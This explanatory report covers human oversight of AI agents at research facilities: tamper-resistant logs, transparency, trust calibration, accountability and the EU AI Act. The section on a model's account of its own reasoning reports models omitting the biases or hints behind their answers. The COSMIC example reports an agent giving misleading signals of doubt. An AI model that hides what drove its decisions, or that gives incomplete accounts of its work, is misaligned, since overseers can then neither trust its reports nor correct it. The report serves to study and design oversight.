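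A simpler safeguard is to prevent the agent from controlling the records used to check its work. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) cannot delete records or alter its own tool-call history. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent wrote the recipes for coating mirrors, but a person entered the measurements that determined its score. Du and colleagues apply the same principle to authorization. An agent's statement that it had permission or finished a task must not replace the record from the system that granted the permission or did the work.

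Privacy is a reason to record less. PegasusAI Studio always records usage and failed runs, but it keeps the text of prompts and the arguments of tool calls only for users who agree, so the record lacks the original request when a user declines. The scheduler also records an agent's jobs as the user's own, so an investigator can't tell from its list whether the person or the agent submitted a job. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* avoids this ambiguity by attributing each record to both the responsible person and the agent.

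Someone also has to be responsible for the log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the logging and that the organizations that deploy agents protect the logs from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them would keep the records consistent.

### Three meanings of transparency

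Developers may call a system transparent because it shows its plan, keeps a trace of its actions, or explains its reasoning. A system that does one of these may not do the others.

A plan shown for approval helps the operator catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts, but the agent may later depart from the plan. A trace shows what the agent actually did. *HiLSVA* (2026) describes an agent for scientific visualization that records both the planned and the executed steps, so users can compare them.

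Even a complete trace doesn't show that the agent had good grounds for what it did. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes the information that influenced a decision from the evidence that supports it. If an agent reads an old calibration file and then chooses a detector angle, the trace shows that the file affected the choice, but someone still has to check whether the calibration was valid that day.

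An explanation is meant to fill this gap by giving the reasons for a decision in words or pictures. Its usefulness depends on whether it is true and how people use it.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

The relevant experiments were done outside scientific facilities. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

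Across five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so they have little reason to check an explanation that takes as long to verify as the problem takes to solve.

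At a beamline, a paragraph explaining why a curve fit is good mostly gives the scientist more to read. A plot of the fit over the raw data lets a scientist see within seconds when there is no peak. The scientist at the National Synchrotron Light Source II caught bad fits from plots like this. A facility that adds explanations should therefore measure acceptance of right and wrong proposals separately, because a rise in overall acceptance could mean that scientists are accepting more wrong ones.

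### A model's account of its own reasoning

Language models can also give convincing reasons that leave out what determined their answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct choice was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can also leave out things that influenced their answers. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, researchers put hints in questions and looked at cases where the model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may well differ for current ones, but a facility still can't assume that a written chain of reasoning is complete.

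An agent's expressions of doubt can also be misleading. In another COSMIC session, a scientist asked the agent to build a control panel for moving samples between two chambers, which required matching the scientist's names for the motors to devices in the control system. The agent flagged one match as uncertain, and the scientist corrected it. The agent also matched "LL Z" to the wrong device without warning, and the scientist had to find that error too. If the scientist had checked only the flagged match, the panel would have kept a control for the wrong motor.

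A model's stated reasons are still worth storing because they can help scientists decide what to check. If the agent writes that it chose an angle because a peak was weak, a scientist can check the peak on the plot and treat the plot, not the agent's explanation, as the evidence.

### Trust that matches reliability

In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust instead of the greatest possible trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that people rely on the system only where it is reliable. Lee and See also wanted trust to have good resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's ability across tasks and situations.

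An average can hide poor resolution. Suppose an assistant makes 200 suggestions about two kinds of detector fault:

| Fault | Suggestions | Correct | Followed by operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage | 100 | 95 | 75 |
| Communication | 100 | 55 | 75 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 150 |

Operators trust the assistant too little on high-voltage faults and too much on communication faults. Their trust looks perfectly calibrated only in the overall figures, where 75% of the suggestions are correct and operators follow 75% of them.

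Even when the totals match within one task, they don't show whether operators followed the right suggestions, as with approval rates. A facility therefore has to record, for each suggestion, whether operators followed it and whether it was correct.

### Proposed measures for the ALICE-FIT assistant

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* includes a plan to measure operators' trust alongside the assistant's performance. ALICE cannot take physics data without this detector, so shifters often have to diagnose its faults under time pressure. The plan has not yet produced results. Its main measures are:

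- **Accuracy:** operators mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect.
- **Time to diagnose:** software logs the time from the first sign of an anomaly to the operator's actions, then compares incidents handled with and without the assistant.
- **Manual interventions:** software counts the commands operators issue in each shift, which the developers hope will fall.
- **Workload and trust:** shifters fill in short questionnaires before the assistant arrives and at intervals afterwards. The team would also track how often they call experts and how quickly they acknowledge alarms.

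These measures are useful, but none captures calibration by itself. An operator who trusts the assistant too much may mark a wrong suggestion as correct. Once the causes of the faults are known, an expert should judge a sample of the suggestions again without seeing the operator's marks. "Partially correct" also needs a written definition, because a suggestion that names the right circuit board but the wrong repair could be dangerous to follow.

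Diagnosis time is measured from when software detects an anomaly, so it excludes any time the fault went undetected. Operators may also use the assistant mainly for difficult faults, which would make it look slow. Switching it on for randomly chosen shifts would give a fairer comparison. Manual interventions could fall because operators have less to do or because they have stopped stepping in when they should.

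The questionnaire becomes informative when staff compare the answers with behaviour on each type of fault. If reported trust rises while accuracy on communication faults stays at 55%, operators need to know about that weakness. Rare faults will remain hard to assess, because collecting 100 suggestions about a fault that occurs twice a month takes more than four years.

### What scientists want from an agent

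Accuracy is only part of what scientists mean by trust. On 25 November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. It identifies five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. The table gives examples of questions that each dimension could raise at a facility.

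| Dimension | A question at a facility |
|---|---|
| Validation | Can someone check the result against the raw data? |
| Privacy | Did the agent open another group's unpublished files? |
| Objectivity | Did it look for evidence against the favoured hypothesis? |
| Accountability | Who verified the result and will stand behind it? |
| Transparency | Which methods and sources did it use? |

Several of the scientists check AI answers against the original publications. They worry about subtle errors in confident replies, and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting what a researcher already believes. Some are excited about faster progress, while others are deeply worried about what would remain for human scientists to do. One early-career biologist limits their use of AI while learning skills they hope to teach.

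The interviews covered seventeen people from an existing research network, so they cannot show how common these views are, and Ai2 itself develops AI tools for scientists. The interviews are more useful for identifying what to test. An analysis agent could get every answer right and still fail on privacy by reading files outside its task, which only a log of file access would reveal. Ai2 proposes tests of this kind but describes them as ideas to develop with scientists.

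### Who answers for a result

Ai2 holds that scientists remain responsible for how work is done when they delegate it to AI. Thareja and colleagues likewise leave scientific intent, review and validation to people. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarizes an essay by Hosseini, Murad and Resnik on the "responsibility gap", in which heavy reliance on agents can leave no human clearly responsible for an error. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a research team might appoint an AI guarantor to take responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work.

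A named guarantor would at least know that checking is their job, but being named does not give them the time or information to do it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

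Suppose an operator has 30 seconds to approve a 400-line script, with no preview of what it will do and 40 beamlines waiting. If the script trips a magnet, the operator's name will be in the log beside the approval. Before treating the approval as a real decision, an investigator should ask whether the operator could have recognized the error, had time to look for it, and was free to refuse. If any answer is no, the people who designed the review share the responsibility and may bear most of it.

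A facility can reduce the problem by asking people to sign off only on what they can judge. The operator can confirm that an action suits the machine's present state, the developer can confirm that the tool passed its tests, and the scientist can confirm that the data support the conclusion. Managers are accountable for whether the reviewers had enough time and training.

In the audit at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, between 44% and 52% of decisions drew on another participant's idea or evidence, and 59–68% of error corrections involved at least two participants. A record that names only one participant therefore often leaves out others who contributed. An automated audit is too uncertain to assign blame. When two people labelled the main purpose of 60 messages, their agreement was only 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the sample deliberately included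 hard cases. Luthra and colleagues therefore rest their findings on overall shares, and anyone judging an individual should read the original messages.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The right measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the article does not generally require a person to approve every action.

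Article 26 separately requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer with no power to refuse would not meet that standard.

Most AI systems that run experiments fall outside these rules. The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which would probably cover an agent built only to operate a beamline. A general commercial assistant is not exempt merely because a laboratory uses it, but Article 14 would apply only if the system counted as high-risk, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include choosing scan points or tuning a research accelerator.

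Other AI systems at the same facility could also count as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants or evaluates staff, possibly including AI that scores how well operators review proposals. AI used as a safety component in a public heating or electricity supply can also qualify, which could matter if a facility sends its waste heat to a nearby town. So can AI in a medical device, so an accelerator centre that treats patients would have to consider its clinical systems separately from its research.

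The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as evaluating staff, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act mainly covers systems supplied or used in the EU, or whose output is used there, so it would not normally govern the control rooms of American facilities such as the Advanced Light Source.
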